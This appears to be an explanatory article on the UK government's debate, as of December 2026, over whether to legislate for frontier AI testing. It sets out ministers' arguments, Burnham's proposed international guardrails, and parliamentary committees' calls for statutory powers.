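As of 7 December 2026, Britain has no law written for frontier AI, and ministers have given no timetable for one, though they have not ruled it out. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in August that he would look at compulsory testing before release if it seemed a better way to protect the public, according to ITPro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation amidst growing ‘rogue AI’ concerns*. He did not want to be "obsessing only with the mechanism". He said voluntary cooperation already gave Britain access to unreleased models, which only the United States also had. Ministers have some reason to protect that arrangement, since companies that cooperate willingly may show the institute more than a law could compel.

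In September Narayan (2026) wrote to the chair of the Commons business committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Disagreement within the government may explain part of the delay. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

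The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave a firmer answer in an interview with the BBC's Laura Kuenssberg on 6 December. He rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He argued that companies in the United States and China develop most of these models, so a British law would have limited effect on how those companies build them, but Britain could lose access to the newest ones. Constantin (2026) reported the same warning in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. Losing access would matter for defence as well as growth, because organisations also use advanced models to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

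The strength of this argument depends on whether companies would really stay away. A law that only made the institute's existing tests compulsory would add little to the costs of a company that already cooperates. Parts of the EU's AI Act that require testing took effect in August 2026, so there should soon be some evidence from Europe, but it will not settle the matter for Britain, whose market is much smaller and easier for companies to give up.

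Burnham's reason for waiting is that countries should agree on common principles first. He told the Commons Liaison Committee on 30 November that AI was approaching the point where it could improve itself with little or no human involvement. The Prime Minister's Office, in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), lists four "guardrails" that he wants other governments to accept:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
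- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact". An international agreement would answer Reynolds's worry, because a company could not escape the rules by avoiding one country. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the summit that would adopt the compact is in November 2027, and that Burnham acknowledged governments might have to start on safeguards earlier. If models improve over the next year as they did between April and December 2026, the compact will come late.

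### Why critics want a law now

The cross-party Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee makes the fullest case for acting in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. The MPs praise the institute but point out that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about an incident, or that a company will act when the institute judges a model more dangerous than the company does. The committee wants a government that answers to Parliament to decide what risk is acceptable.

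It identifies ten gaps, including the lack of powers to obtain access to models, require incident reports, and restrict or halt a release. One of its proposals is a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm, whereas the white paper planned no new duty for developers.

The committee also lists weak controls on what companies do with models before release. Compulsory tests before a public launch would not fill this gap. If a company uses an unreleased model to build the next one, the process that worries Burnham can go on for months without triggering a test.

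Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, questioned Burnham at the Liaison Committee hearing. In the transcript he published, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Byrne welcomes the four principles and says they echo his committee's report. The two men therefore agree on much of what developers should do, and differ mainly over whether Britain should make it compulsory before other countries do. Byrne also pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's work. Burnham replied that some people in the AI laboratories had told him intervention was needed. If they meant it, companies are perhaps less likely to abandon Britain over a testing law than Reynolds fears, though the people Burnham spoke to may have had international rules in mind.

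The committee's report also gives ministers some support. The committee accepts that most developers of the most advanced models are outside Britain's jurisdiction, and it wants an international convention alongside domestic law.

Other critics want different laws. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive legislation, with obligations that increase with the risk a system poses. On 20 November the government replied by stressing the role of existing specialist regulators. This is essentially the approach in the 2023 white paper, and Birtwistle's objection about gaps applies to it too.

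*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers have asked Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel. The government said a ban was not the right approach. Warner spoke only for himself when he raised a possible ban in 2023, so the idea has gained a good deal of political support since.

Ministers may be seeking some of the disputed powers through their Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would tighten rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. In October the government proposed an extra clause that would give it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. If Smith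 is right, the proposal is in tension with Reynolds's claim that no single country could pass a law making testing compulsory. The clause would still differ from the law he rejected, because ministers could choose when to use the power, whereas compulsory testing would apply to every advanced model. Burnham has accepted that the bill does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI.
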